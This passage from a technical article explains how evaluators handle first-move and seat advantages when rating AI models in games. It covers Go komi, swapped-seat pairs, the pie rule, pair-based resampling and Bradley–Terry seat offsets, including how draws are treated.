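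The table dates from August 2020. For 9×9, KataGo's developers have since trained a specialised network and used it to build the opening books. They last enlarged the books in February 2026, which changed the evaluation of various lines of play but left fair komi at 6 under Japanese rules and 7 under Chinese-style rules, the same whole numbers as in 2020. For 19×19, *What is the "Strong bot based fair komi" for 19x19* gives finer estimates from another large KataGo network, which puts Black's chance of winning at 55.2% with a komi of 5.5 and 48.9% with 6.5. These figures imply a fair komi of 6.3 again and a slope of 0.25. KataGo has continued training since 2020, so its current networks may give somewhat different values.

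### Territory and area scoring

Chinese rules use area scoring, under which Black's lead on a 19×19 board is nearly always odd. KataGo's estimates of Black's chance of winning are therefore almost the same at 5.5 komi (55%) and 6.5 (56%), but fall to 41% at 7.5. Under Japanese rules, the estimates at the same three values are 56%, 49% and 42%. Raising komi from 5.5 to 7.5 has about the same total effect under both rules, but with area scoring the whole effect comes when komi passes 7.

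On boards with an even number of intersections, Black's win rate drops as komi passes even numbers instead of odd ones. On 12×12, Black's estimated win rate is 59% at 6 komi, about 42% from 6.5 to 7.5, and 29% at 8.

Wu and colleagues' network learned the same steps from its training games. In one position, its estimate of Black's win rate was 51% at both 3.5 and 4.5 komi, 42% at both 5.5 and 6.5, and 34% at both 7.5 and 8.5. A single slope can describe these steps per two points of komi, but not per point.

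KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* explains how Japanese and area scores are linked on a 9×9 board, which has 81 intersections. If Black leads by 6 under Japanese rules, Black normally also gets the last neutral intersection, which is worth one point only under area scoring, so the area lead is 7. If Black leads by 7 under Japanese rules, the neutral intersections split evenly and the lead stays at 7. Rare exceptions include seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other and Japanese rules ignore any territory inside.

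On 19×19, programs can't yet predict in the opening who will get the last neutral intersection. Black therefore gains half a point on average from area scoring, and the fair komi should be about half a point higher than under Japanese rules. KataGo's estimates are consistent with this, giving Black a 49% chance of winning both with a komi of 7 under Chinese rules and with 6.5 under Japanese rules.

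This leaves China without a fair half-point komi for a player like KataGo, because Black's win rate is 56% at 6.5 and 41% at 7.5. Fairbairn's copy of Leela Zero, another strong program, gave Black a 42.7% win rate at 7.5, so the result isn't unique to KataGo. Bill Spight suggested a komi of exactly 7 and guessed that professionals would then tie less than 5% of their games.

At least one program has lost a game because it used the komi from a different set of rules. Many early programs had networks trained only for 7.5 komi, and their developers also used them in games with 6.5 komi because the one-point difference seldom changes the winner. Wu and colleagues report that the difference did change the winner in a game that DeepZenGo lost to Mi Yuting, one of the world's top players, at the World Go Championship.

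### Do stronger players need more komi?

Go players often claim that fair komi rises with strength. In Fairbairn's thread, a player called moha argues that weak players make poor use of the first move, while White's komi is worth the same number of points whoever is playing. Another player in the thread rightly asked moha for a source. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) also states that the relevant komi increases with strength, but only in passing and without data.

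The argument is plausible for beginners, since two players who placed stones at random would presumably gain little from going first. It is less clear that the effect continues among good players.

Part of the claim may come from confusing the slope of the win-rate curve with its location, which is the fair komi. Suppose the fair komi is 7 for everyone and the actual komi is 7.5. With a slope of 0.12, Black wins 48.5% of games, which looks fair in any normal sample. With a slope of 0.7, Black wins 41%, and between perfect players Black would always lose. The extra half point affects results more as players improve, even though the fair komi stays the same. SAI's rising β and KataGo's steep curve both support the idea that the slope increases with strength.

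On 9×9, the same two programs differ in how sharply the win rate changes with komi. At a komi of 7.5 under area scoring, three strong SAI networks won about 30% of their games as Black against themselves, while KataGo's estimate for Black is 13%. Against one weaker network, the SAI networks did better with Black than with White, so the balance also depends on the pairing. In chess, White's advantage seems to shrink as the players get stronger. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) reports that White's expected score in games between copies of the chess program Stockfish was 53.4% at the weakest setting and 51.8% at the strongest, assuming equal draw rates in its two sets of games.

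Evidence from Go about where fair komi lies mostly goes against the claim. Mamumamu's count implies a fair komi of about 6.7 for Japanese professionals, compared with about 6.3 under similar rules for KataGo, which is much stronger. Similarly, in November 2020 a player noticed that an older, smaller KataGo network still rated Black's chances higher at a komi of 6.5, whereas the larger one rated White's slightly higher.

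Chinese league games show a similar pattern among people. According to *Komi and winrate statistics*, Black had won 43.7% of 254 games in the top league partway through the 2025 season, at a komi of 7.5. In the third-tier C league, Black won close to 54%, over roughly four times as many games. The gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the C-league records are incomplete. A difference in slope can't explain it either, because a flatter curve would move Black's win rate closer to 50% but not past it. If these figures are representative, fair komi is higher for the weaker professionals than for the stronger ones.

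The reverse has happened in Japan. Fairbairn writes in sorin's thread that Black did better in leagues and title matches than in the preliminary rounds, which fits the claim. But in 2020, White was slightly ahead when the preliminaries were excluded. Each point is clearly worth more between stronger players, but there is no good evidence that fair komi keeps rising with strength among professionals, and the comparison with KataGo suggests that it falls slightly.

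### Country and time limit

Fairbairn also counted almost 48,000 games played from 2004 to 2018 in Japan, Korea, China and Taiwan. White's yearly share of wins ranged from 48.2% to 52.8% and averaged about 50.8%. Another player in the thread calculated that if both colours were equally likely to win, White would do at least this well only about once in 6,000 tries. Black was slightly ahead in Japan, but Fairbairn found that games elsewhere consistently favoured White.

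Differences in komi and scoring rules could explain this without any effect of nationality. Fairbairn's count mixes several komis and scoring systems, and Chinese games used a komi of 7.5 throughout those years. KataGo's estimates of Black's winning chances are 41% at that komi under Chinese rules and 49% at 6.5 under Japanese rules, so we would expect White to do better in China even if the players were identical. To separate the effect of country from that of the rules, we would need games between similar players under the same rules in each country.

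The balance between Black and White also changes over time. White's share of wins rose to 51.8% in 2017 and 52.8% in 2018. Fairbairn considered whether professionals copying AI openings had caused the rise, but he doubted it because White had also reached 52.1% in 2011, before those programs existed. In China, Black later recovered and won more than half of all games from 2023 to 2025, with no change in komi. One contributor attributes this recovery to training with AI, which would mean that the same tools helped White before they helped Black.

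The largest reported difference is between time limits. According to Fairbairn, Black wins over 56% of games in Japan that have even shorter time limits than the NHK tournament's quick games. If the komi was 6.5 and each point of komi changed Black's win rate by 3.1 percentage points, the fair komi for such games would be about 8.4.

This conflicts with the claim about strength. People play worse when they have less time, so if weaker play lowered fair komi, Black should do worse in fast games. moha noticed this and suggested that fast games have a different style. White's defence might take more careful calculation than Black's attack, for example, but nobody in the thread tested moha's explanation.

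The 56% figure may also be due to chance. Fairbairn doesn't give the number of games and describes the Japanese figures on time limits as small-scale. With fewer than about 350 games, a result of 56% would be within two standard errors of the 50.65% that Mamumamu found for Japanese games overall. Fairbairn says Black also has a sizeable edge in the major title games, which have some of the longest time limits, so his figures don't show a steady trend from slow games to fast ones.

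## Choosing between swapping seats, changing the rules and adjusting the results

Fair komi depends on the players, the board and the rules, so a seat offset from one contest may not fit another. Evaluators who plan the matches themselves can often do without one. If two models play twice and swap seats for the second game, the seat advantage cancels whatever its size. Evaluators can also draw seats at random, change the rules to make the seats more equal, or correct the results after play.

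### Random seats

Assigning seats at random takes no extra work and favours nobody in the long run, which is good enough for Japanese professional Go, with its thousands of games a year. In a short match, though, one player can easily get the first move much more often than the other. When two models play 40 games, there is about a 15% chance that one of them moves first in 25 or more. If the models are equally good and the first mover wins two-thirds of games, that model should score at least 54%.

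Giving each model exactly 20 first moves removes this error, but the error is small. An even split lowers the variance of the win rate (the square of its standard error) by 11% if the first mover wins two-thirds of games, and by only 1% if the first mover wins 55%. Most of the noise comes from the games themselves. Replaying the same opening or deal with the seats swapped can remove some of that noise too.

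### What a swapped pair cancels

Let d be the strength difference s(A) − s(B), and suppose A has the first seat in game 1 and the second seat in game 2. With a seat offset of k, A's log-odds of winning are d + k in game 1 and d − k in game 2. Their average is d, so nobody has to estimate k.

Evaluators see wins, not log-odds, but k drops out of those as well. Suppose every game has a winner and the first result doesn't affect the second. A's odds of winning are e^(d+k) in game 1 and e^(d−k) in game 2, and multiplying them gives

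chance that A wins both ÷ chance that B wins both = e^(d+k) × e^(d−k) = e^(2d)

If A wins 75% of games from the first seat and 40% from the second, then over 200 pairs A should win both games in 60, B should win both in 30, and they should split the other 110. So d is half the natural logarithm of 60/30, or 0.35, which is 60 Elo points. The split pairs don't enter the calculation, because in each one the same seat won both games.

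A's plain win rate over these games is 57.5%, which converts to only 53 Elo points. Averaging over both seats gives exactly 50% for equal models, but it understates the gap between unequal ones. The error is negligible when the seat advantage is small, but it becomes serious as the advantage grows. A model with a 174-point lead wins 73% of games when the seats are equal, but only 61% of seat-balanced games if the first seat is worth 350 points. A Bradley–Terry fit that ignores seats also understates the gap.

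This calculation doesn't require k to be the same for other models. Whatever k is for A and B, it cancels out in their own games, and the result compares their average strengths over the two seats.

Swapping seats on the same deal cancels the luck of the deal in the same way. If an opening or a shuffled deck gives the first seat an extra advantage c, A's log-odds are d + k + c in game 1 and d − k − c in game 2. If the two games start from different deals, with advantages c₁ and c₂, the difference between c₁ and c₂ stays in the result as noise. Luck later in the game doesn't cancel this way. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues replay the same poker hands with the seats exchanged, and note that the situations still diverge as the models act differently.

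Swapping seats means playing each opening twice, but this adds no games for an evaluator who already planned to play 40. It does reduce the number of openings those games can cover from 40 to 20.

The order of the two games can matter too. *Fairer Chess* (Brams and Ismail, 2021) cites a study of expert chess matches in which both players had White equally often, yet the one who had White in the first game won 57% of the matches. Computers can show order effects for other reasons. In *Testing with Openings and "Repeat" Option*, OliverBr noticed that the second engine always did better when the first engine had White at the start of every pair, and suspected that the engines kept stored analysis from the previous game. Alternating which side starts the pair fixes the imbalance, and clearing each model's memory between games removes the suspected cause. Memory must be cleared in the poker setup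 used by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, because they reveal both players' cards after each hand and a model that remembered the first run would know the cards in the second.

### More than two seats

Three contestants can sit in six orders, four in 24 and five in 120. Playing every order, as one Mahjong experiment did with all 24, balances both who sits in each seat and who sits next to whom. If two copies of one model play two copies of another, only six of the 24 arrangements are distinct.

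A design that needs fewer matches moves everyone along one seat after each match. With four contestants, four matches put each contestant in each seat once. However, each contestant always acts after the same opponent, so the rotation doesn't correct for the advantage of following an opponent who tends to leave good opportunities behind.

### Changing the rules

Komi changes which results count as wins, so players have reason to adapt to it. An evaluator applies a statistical offset after the games are over, so it can't affect the moves. If the offset is wrong, the evaluator can change it and refit the same games, but correcting a komi takes new games because players might have made different moves under another value.

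A rule change can also make a model play a game it wasn't trained on. DeepZenGo lost to Mi Yuting because its network had been trained with only one komi, and a language model trained on text about thousands of ordinary chess games may be weaker at a modified version. That is a drawback if the benchmark is meant to measure ordinary chess.

A rule change can make games more informative when one seat nearly always wins. If moving first is worth 400 Elo points, the first player wins 91% of games between equals, and an evaluator needs about three times as many games to measure strength as precisely as with even games. Swapping seats or fitting an offset removes the bias, but the evaluator still needs the extra games. In Four in a Row, the first player can force a win, so two perfect players would each win one game of every seat-swapped pair. To tell strong players apart in such a game, the evaluator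 needs different starting positions or different rules.

The pie rule balances a game without anyone having to know the right komi. One player sets the terms and the other picks the seat, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. In the version Cauwet and colleagues study, one player makes Black's first move, and the opponent then decides who continues as Black. In Go, one player could name the komi and the other could choose a colour. Either way, the first player does best by making the terms as even as possible.

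The pie rule also affects how often the stronger player wins. Cauwet and colleagues describe an invented game with two opening moves, one of which almost guarantees a win for Black, whichever player has that side. Without the pie rule, the player who draws Black almost always wins, so the stronger player wins only 50.005% of the time. With the rule, players avoid offering that move, and the stronger player wins 75% of the time. In another invented game, the pie rule lowers the stronger player's win rate from 95% to 90%.

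The pie rule's calculated effect in real games ranged from large to almost none. In the connection game Y on a small board, it widened the gap between the strongest and weakest of seven programs from 947 to 1,186 Elo points. In 5×5 NoGo, a relative of Go without captures, the gap stayed at 186. These figures assume that the programs choose openings and sides perfectly. When the NoGo programs chose their own first moves, without the pie rule, the gap was 240 points, so they also differed in how well they chose openings. A benchmark with a pie rule would similarly test whether a model can recognise an even position, which may be useful to know but is a different skill from playing one well.

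Brams and Ismail propose a small change to chess instead. After White's first move, Black would move twice, White would move twice, and then the players would alternate as usual. They argue that players would no longer need to play both colours, so a knockout tournament could take twice as many players. Their evidence is that Stockfish rated most of the likely lines after four common first moves as level or nearly level. This is promising, but engine assessments of standard-chess positions don't show how often each side would win once players had adapted. Randomising the back-row pieces, as in Chess960, doesn't solve the problem either. Banks (2026) reports in *Chess960 still results in white having an advantage, finds study* that White still has an advantage.

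### What current benchmarks do

Most current benchmarks balance the seats and leave the rules alone. In poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have each pair of models play 10,000 hands twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. With ten models, the total is 900,000 hands. The models play in batches of 100 hands so that they have time to adapt to each other.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) describes the larger system that now runs on the same platform, with 39 models and ten games. Where seats can matter, the scheduler can create mirrored matches that use the same random seed, the number from which the program generates the deal or starting position. Most games have a limit of 20 matches per seat order. The scheduler sets up fewer when it is already clear which model is better, so it could stop after playing only one match of a mirrored pair. To prevent this,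 the unplayed match stays on the list of matches to play, however clear the result already is.

The ratings have no term for seats, so they rely on this balance. Plomecka and colleagues tested the approach on simulated tournaments of 30 models with known strengths. With a 60-point Elo advantage for the first seat and more draws, the rank correlation between the estimated and true strengths was 0.992, the same as without the seat advantage. The simulation gave every model the same advantage, and 60 points shrinks the estimated gaps by only about 3%. Some of the real games have a larger seat advantage. In Dark Hex, a connection game in which players can't see each other's stones, the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games, which is an advantage of about 82 Elo points.

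*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) alternates seats exactly when testing agents for the card game Exploding Kittens. In the main round robin, 50 agents played 500 games per pair, and the first mover won 63.4% of the 612,500 games. Its description of the tests doesn't mention repeated decks. If each game used a new shuffle, alternating seats cancelled the average advantage of moving first but not the luck of individual shuffles, though that luck matters less over 500 games than over 40.

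Seats are harder to balance with three players than with two. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it in ten strategy board games. Each game had 48 three-player matches, and every combination played 12 of them, four in each seat. Playing every possible trio in every order would have taken 1,320 matches per game. The shorter schedule balances the seats but not the opponents faced from each seat, so a combination could by luck meet weaker opponents when playing from its worst seat.

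Chess programmers have long used the full swapped pair. Debian's *cutechess cli.6*, the manual for a program that runs engine matches, describes a "repeat" option that plays each opening twice so that both engines play both sides. Cute Chess' *Automate chess engine tournaments* gives an example with four engines and 120 games, in which each encounter is two games with the same opening and the colours switched.

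Playing each opening twice with the seats swapped cancels the advantage it gives one side, so testers can choose lopsided openings. Balanced openings between strong engines mostly end in draws, which give little evidence of which engine is stronger. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl expected a set of unbalanced openings to lower the draw rate in Stockfish's tests from around 90% to around 50%.

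If an opening is too lopsided, though, the same colour wins both games. In the discussion *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a contributor played 1,000 games between two copies of Stockfish, one allowed to search twice as many positions as the other. The handicapped copy still won 122 games, and the contributor concluded that about a quarter of the 500 openings were too unbalanced. In the final of one computer championship, the engines play each of 50 openings once per colour. Brams and Ismail report that White won all 49 decisive games in two successive finals, so an engine won a pair only when it won as White and drew as Black.

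### The pair as the unit of resampling

To find the uncertainty of a rating, evaluators often use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws results at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the rating each time. Drawing single games treats them as independent, but the two games in a swapped pair share an opening or a deal. If ρ is the correlation between A's two results and σ² is the variance of one result, the variance of A's average score in a pair is

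σ² × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

An opening that favours White helps A in one game and hurts A in the other, which makes ρ, the correlation between A's two results, negative. Treating the games as independent then overstates the uncertainty. The correlation can also be positive, for example if a deal suits one model's style from either seat. With ρ at 0.3, intervals based on single games would be about 12% too narrow. Resampling whole pairs gives correct intervals in both cases without needing to know ρ.

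In a discussion begun by Michel (2019), *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, Kai Laskos reports the extreme case, in which an engine plays an exact copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. The copies played the same moves after switching colours, so every pair ended level. The variance between pairs was therefore zero, but a bootstrap of single games would still have produced error bars.

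Fishtest, the system that tests changes to Stockfish, counts the result of each pair instead of each game. As Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains, a pair has five possible scores, from two losses to two wins, and counting them this way leads to "a substantial saving of testing resources". The guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the results of one engine test, with 2,093 pairs:

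| Points the new engine scored in the pair | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 130 | 455 | 782 | 570 | 156 |

The new engine scored 52.0%. The standard error is 0.563 percentage points if the 4,186 games count as independent and 0.555 if the pairs of games count as independent, so using pairs lowers the variance by only 3%. Michel found a 15% reduction in Stockfish tests, and Laskos found reductions of 9% to 17% in his own. The size of the reduction depends mostly on how much the openings vary in the advantage they give. Laskos estimated from games between copies of Stockfish that this advantage had a standard deviation of roughly 50 to 70 Elo points. His smallest reduction, 9%, came from openings he had selected for balance.

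A forum member objected that colour-reversed games aren't independent. Grant (2024), in *Self testing vs Gauntlets*, replied that this might be a problem for some tools but not for Fishtest and OpenBench, which count pairs of games. According to the Stockfish blog, which also uses pairs to report progress, version 14 won four times as many pairs as it lost against an earlier version.

Plomecka and colleagues compared the two methods on their own data. Drawing mirrored matches together made the intervals 12% narrower in a bargaining game and 10% narrower in poker, where the deal matters a lot. For the overall ratings across ten games, the average width was 13.8 Elo points with both methods. Their published intervals come from single matches, and the choice makes little difference to the ranking here.

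The right unit to sample can be larger than a pair. If four contestants play a deal in all 24 seating orders, those 24 matches form one unit. Zhang and colleagues sample whole three-player matches, since one player's win is another's loss. In separate experiments that repeat a starting position and seat over four matches, they sample all four together.

### When an offset is still needed

Old games can't be replayed with the colours exchanged, but their results can be adjusted for White's advantage. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* compares White's results in about 2.1 million games played after 1990 with the scores predicted by the players' ratings. White scored 0.041 points per game more than predicted, which the article describes as comparable to 35 Elo points. This correction requires only the ratings and colours, so it works even though the database has no swapped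 pairs.

New records can also be unbalanced. Ananda Kumar's agents always moved first during training, and one of them won 66.0% of its games near the end of a run. Most of that success could come from the seat, since the first mover won 63.4% of the games in the later round robin. Subtracting the log-odds of 63.4% from those of 66.0% leaves 0.11, equivalent to a 53% win rate with the seats shared evenly. This correction is rough because the training opponents differed from those in the round robin.

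If a connection fails during one game, leaving its pair incomplete, the evaluator can replay that game, discard the other game too, or keep the other game and use an offset to account for its seat. Replaying is best if both models are still available. Forfeits differ from technical failures because they are evidence about the model. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues count a game as a loss if a chess model fails to produce a legal move in four attempts, which keeps the pair complete. If they deleted those games instead, a model that made more illegal moves with Black would be left with mostly White games. An offset would correct for the extra games with White, but not for the deleted losses.

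A match can't be replayed with the seats swapped once one of the models is withdrawn. Six of the 39 models in Plomecka and colleagues' study left the schedule in early October 2026, and some newer models never played them. As a result, 293 of the 6,972 combinations of two models and a game have no matches. These gaps don't unbalance the seats, because neither match in the pair was played. But if a model leaves after the first match, that match can only count fairly with an estimate of the seat advantage.

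Cost is the other reason to use an offset. A 100-hand poker match in the same study cost about $35 in model fees. At that price, playing the same four-player match in all 24 seating orders would cost about $840. Eight different models can fill the Werewolf roles in 840 ways, not counting speaking order. For that reason, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimate the effect of each role from about 31,000 games with varying line-ups.

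## Estimating one seat offset from match records

When the seats in a set of matches are unbalanced and nobody can play the missing games, the seat offset has to come from the results themselves. The standard method fits the offset and the ratings together, using Davidson and Beaver's extension of the Bradley–Terry model. Statisticians usually write its formula with θ (theta) for a contestant's strength and γ (gamma) for the seat offset, instead of s and k:

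log-odds that i beats j when i has the first seat = θᵢ − θⱼ + γ

If j moves first, γ is subtracted instead. A negative γ means that the second seat is the better one.

Switching seats changes the seat's contribution to a contestant's log-odds from +γ to −γ, and some publications report the full difference, 2γ, as the advantage. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) estimated an advantage of 0.363 for White from 24,888 US Chess Open games. His formula halves this value, so γ in the notation used here is 0.18, or 32 Elo points.

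*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) extends the home-advantage formula to any measured feature of a match, so an evaluator could add a term for the type of opening or the length of an answer alongside the seat term.

### Matching observed wins to expected wins

Maximum likelihood is the search for the most probable strengths and offset. Butler and Whelan explain that the fit is complete when the formula's predictions for the schedule match each contestant's actual number of wins and the actual number of first-seat wins across all matches. Once the schedule is known, the fit depends only on these win totals, as it does with the likelihood in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010).

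Suppose A and B play 2,000 games. A wins 620 of the 1,000 in which it moves first and 540 of the 1,000 in which it moves second, for a total of 1,160. B wins 460 of the games in which it moves first, so the first seat wins 620 + 460 = 1,080. A computer might start with equal strengths and no offset, which predicts 1,000 wins each for A and the first seat. Both predictions are too low, so the computer raises A's strength and the offset γ, recalculates, and repeats until the predictions match the actual totals.

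With only two models, the answer can also be found by hand. A's win rate of 62% in the first seat has log-odds of 0.490, and its 54% in the second has log-odds of 0.160:

θ(A) − θ(B) + γ = 0.490

θ(A) − θ(B) − γ = 0.160

Half the sum is the strength difference, 0.325, or 56 Elo points. Half the difference is the offset, 0.165, or 29 Elo points.

The log-odds of a win rate p from n games have a standard error of about 1/√(np(1−p)), which is 0.065 for the first seat and 0.063 for the second. The strength difference and the offset each therefore have a standard error of √(0.065² + 0.063²)/2, or about 0.045. That is 8 Elo points, so the offset could plausibly be from 13 to 44 Elo points.

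Now suppose A had moved first in 80% of the games, with the same win rate in each seat. Its overall win rate would be 60.4%, which converts to a lead of 73 Elo points instead of 56. The extra 17 points come from the seat, which adds γ to A's log-odds in 80% of the games and subtracts γ in the other 20%, for an average gain of about 0.6γ.

An error in γ carries over to the rating gap in the same proportion. If γ is wrong by 8 Elo points, the corrected rating gap in the 80% schedule is wrong by about 5. The error cancels when the seats are shared evenly.

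The same calculation works for any number of contestants. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to the free statistics package BradleyTerry2, fits the results of seven baseball teams with and without a home advantage. The estimated offset is 0.302, with a standard error of 0.131, so playing at home multiplies a team's odds of winning by about 1.35. The fit without the offset understates every other team's lead over Baltimore, the weakest team, and adding the offset increases those leads by 2% to 3%.

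### What the matches have to contain

Ratings are only comparable if the matches connect the contestants. If two groups of models never play each other, the results contain no information about which group is stronger. If they do play but one group wins every match, the most probable gap between them is infinite. Butler and Whelan cite a 1957 result by Ford that covers both cases for the model without an offset. Finite ratings exist if and only if, however the contestants are divided into two groups, each group won at least one game against the other.

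Estimating the offset also requires contestants to change seats. They didn't in one experiment in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on negotiation exercises from business school courses. Students negotiated the price of a property with GPT-5, always with the students as sellers and GPT-5 as the buyer. In 68 deals, GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the surplus, the gap between the seller's lowest acceptable price and the buyer's highest.

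A share of 60.3% has log-odds of 0.42. GPT-5 may have been the better negotiator by 0.42, the buyer may have had an advantage of 0.42, or both may have contributed. No analysis of these deals can separate the explanations, because they predict the same shares. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the model's bargaining ability. But in another of their price negotiations, played between language models, one role had an advantage of 0.47, more than the whole difference between GPT-5 and the students. In a separate exercise about a job offer, where they assigned the roles at random, the students captured 53.8%, and the difference from an even split was well within chance.

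An offset can sometimes be estimated even if no pair ever swaps seats. Suppose A always opens against B, B against C, and C against A, and the opener wins 54% of games in each pairing. The log-odds are then 0.16 in each pairing. Adding them around the loop cancels the strengths and leaves 3γ = 0.48, so γ is 0.16. This assumes that odds multiply. Three models that beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, could produce the same record in a game with no seat advantage. Playing some of the matches with the seats swapped would show which explanation is right.

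### When the stronger side usually moves first

A simple way to estimate γ is to count how often the first seat wins and convert that win rate to log-odds. This works if the players are about equal or the organisers draw the seats by lot, as in professional Go. It fails if stronger players get the first seat more often.

In the example where A moves first in 80% of 2,000 games, the player moving first wins 1,176 games, or 58.8%. That converts to an offset of 62 Elo points, more than twice the correct 29, because much of the apparent seat advantage comes from A's strength. If B had moved first in 80% of the games instead, the player moving first would have won only 49.2%, and moving first would look slightly harmful.

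Fitting γ together with the strengths avoids this error because the model compares A's results in one seat with A's results in the other. The fit still gives 56 and 29 Elo points in the 80% schedule. Because B has the first seat in fewer games, the standard error of the offset rises from 0.045 to 0.056. If B had the first seat in only 20 of the 2,000 games, the standard error would be 0.23, which is larger than the offset.

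The simple count is unreliable when the players are mismatched, even if each plays first equally often. If A's lead were 2 in log-odds (about 350 Elo points) and γ were still 0.165, the first seat would win only 51.7% of games, and the simple count would give an offset of 12 Elo points. A would win most games from either seat, so the seat would change few results.

The joint fit can also overestimate γ if the strong models usually move first. Many rating programs add a penalty or a prior, an assumption that pulls ratings towards each other until enough games show that they differ. With the prior in Bayeselo, a free program for rating chess software, a single win puts the winner 82 points ahead, and ten wins out of ten put it 338 points ahead, according to Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating*. This prevents absurd ratings from short matches, but it can also make the strength gaps too small. The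 fit can then attribute the unexplained wins to the seat.

The fit also can't correct for changes in strength that it doesn't account for. If a company's agent has a larger computing budget whenever it plays first, its first-seat results will be better for reasons unrelated to the seat. Adding more games of the same kind only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Drawing the seats at random after fixing everything else about the match prevents the problem.

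### How many games an offset needs

A win rate near 50%, measured over n games, has a standard error of about 50/√n percentage points. That is 5 points for 100 games and 1 point for 2,500. Halving the error takes four times as many games. Near 50%, one percentage point equals about 0.04 in log-odds, or 7 Elo points. If each player takes each seat equally often, the offset therefore has a standard error of roughly 347/√n Elo points.

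The table applies this to several sets of games, assuming that the games are independent and the players evenly matched. The figures for the card game Exploding Kittens use Ananda Kumar's match counts.

| Set of games | Games | Standard error of the win rate (percentage points) | Standard error of the offset (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of models in Kaggle's chess matches | 40 | 7.9 | 55 |
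| One language model against one trained agent in Exploding Kittens | 200 | 3.5 | 25 |
| Ten chess models with 40 games per pair | 1,800 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Japanese professional Go, 2003–2017 | 58,559 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 50 trained agents in Exploding Kittens | 612,500 | 0.06 | 0.4 |

The trained agents could play 500 to 2,000 games per pair, but Ananda Kumar limited the language models to 200 because each of their moves is slow. For a single pair, 200 games are too few to detect an offset of 29 Elo points. With about 590 games, the estimated offset would average two standard errors, but it would still fall below that threshold by chance about half the time.

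Sharing one γ across a pool solves much of this problem, since every pair of players contributes to the same estimate. Unevenly matched pairs contribute less, because a game's information about the offset is proportional to p(1−p). A game with a 90% favourite provides 36% as much information as an even game, and one with a 99% favourite provides 4%. If games share an opening or a deal, the standard errors should come from resampling whole swapped pairs of games.

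### Draws and near-certain results

Plomecka and colleagues count a draw as half a win and half a loss. Butler and Whelan note that this breaks the model's assumption that every game has a winner, but can work well for estimating strengths. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) also use half points in *POLYRATING*, a rating system that fits a shared position effect along with the ratings. They tried several models with an explicit term for draws and found that these offered no significant advantage.

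Counting draws as half points has a larger effect on the offset, because every draw pulls the first seat's score towards 50%. In Glickman's fit, White wins 54.5% of the decisive games between two equal players of average strength, or 32 Elo points. About 24% of games between such players are draws. Counting those as half points gives White a score of 53.4%, or 24 Elo points. If 90% of games were draws, as in Stockfish's tests with balanced openings, the same split of decisive games would give White 50.45%, or 3 Elo points.

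The alternative is to treat a draw as a third outcome. In a 1970 model by Davidson, an extra parameter sets how common draws are, and draws are most likely between equal players. With an order effect added, the odds of a win against a loss still depend only on θᵢ − θⱼ and γ.

Bayeselo uses a different formula with its own draw term. Coulom fitted this term and White's advantage together to 29,610 games between chess programs, and the advantage came out at about 33 Elo points. Under Bayeselo's default settings, White is expected to win 41% of games between equal players, draw 27% and lose 32%. The same results would give White an advantage of 42 Elo points if draws were ignored and 30 if they counted as half points. An offset of 33 therefore can't be copied into another rating program without checking how both programs handle draws.

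Seats also change what a draw implies about strength. After one draw, Bayeselo rates the player who had Black 10 points above the other. If the two kept drawing with the same colours, the gap would approach 33 points.

Default settings can fit a new pool poorly. A tester in *CCRL question re bayeselo* (2024), a forum thread about a chess-engine rating list, reports that refitting the draw term to the list's own games gave 194, twice the default of 97. The command that refits the draw term also refits White's advantage, which is safer than assuming an old estimate still applies.

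When one model wins nearly every game, the results contain almost no information about the seat. Suppose a strong model wins 99 of 100 games when it moves first and 97 of 100 when it moves second. The formula gives an offset of 97 Elo points, with a standard error of about 100. If one of those 99 wins had been a loss, the offset would be 36.

If the model wins every game from both seats, its estimated strength is infinite, and its games drop out of the calculation of γ. If the first seat always wins, γ is infinite, as it would be for perfect players in Four in a Row. Ordinary fitting programs may then run until they reach their iteration limit. BradleyTerry2 offers a bias-reduced fit that always gives finite estimates, and *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adds a penalty to the home-advantage model for the same purpose. The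 finite estimate depends partly on the penalty, so it shouldn't be read as a measurement of the advantage's size.

### Splitting a surplus instead of winning

A negotiation produces more than a winner. In *PieArena*, each side has a private fallback if the talks fail, and the surplus is what the two gain over their fallbacks by agreeing. The result is the share of that surplus each side captures. Zhu and colleagues adapt the Bradley–Terry model to these shares:

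log-odds of side 1's average share = θᵢ − θⱼ + γx + φₛ

The strengths have the same meaning as before. The variable x is +1 if side 1 speaks first and −1 if side 2 does, so γ is the effect of speaking first. φₛ (phi) is the advantage of side 1's role in scenario s. Individual shares vary around the average according to a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and each scenario has its own amount of variation.

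Thirteen language models negotiated in three scenarios: a job offer, a licence for an invention and the price of a contractor's work. Each pair of models met 12 times per scenario, six times with each assignment of roles, and each model spoke first in three of those six matches. The full schedule had 2,808 negotiations, and the researchers ran it in two modes. In base mode the models worked unaided, while in pro mode added software had them keep track of the offers and plan each turn.

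A positive estimate below means an advantage for the first speaker or for the role of side 1. Standard errors are in brackets. The role effects come from the fits to all three scenarios.

| Effect | Base mode | Pro mode |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking first, all three scenarios | −0.109 (0.013) | −0.039 (0.015) |
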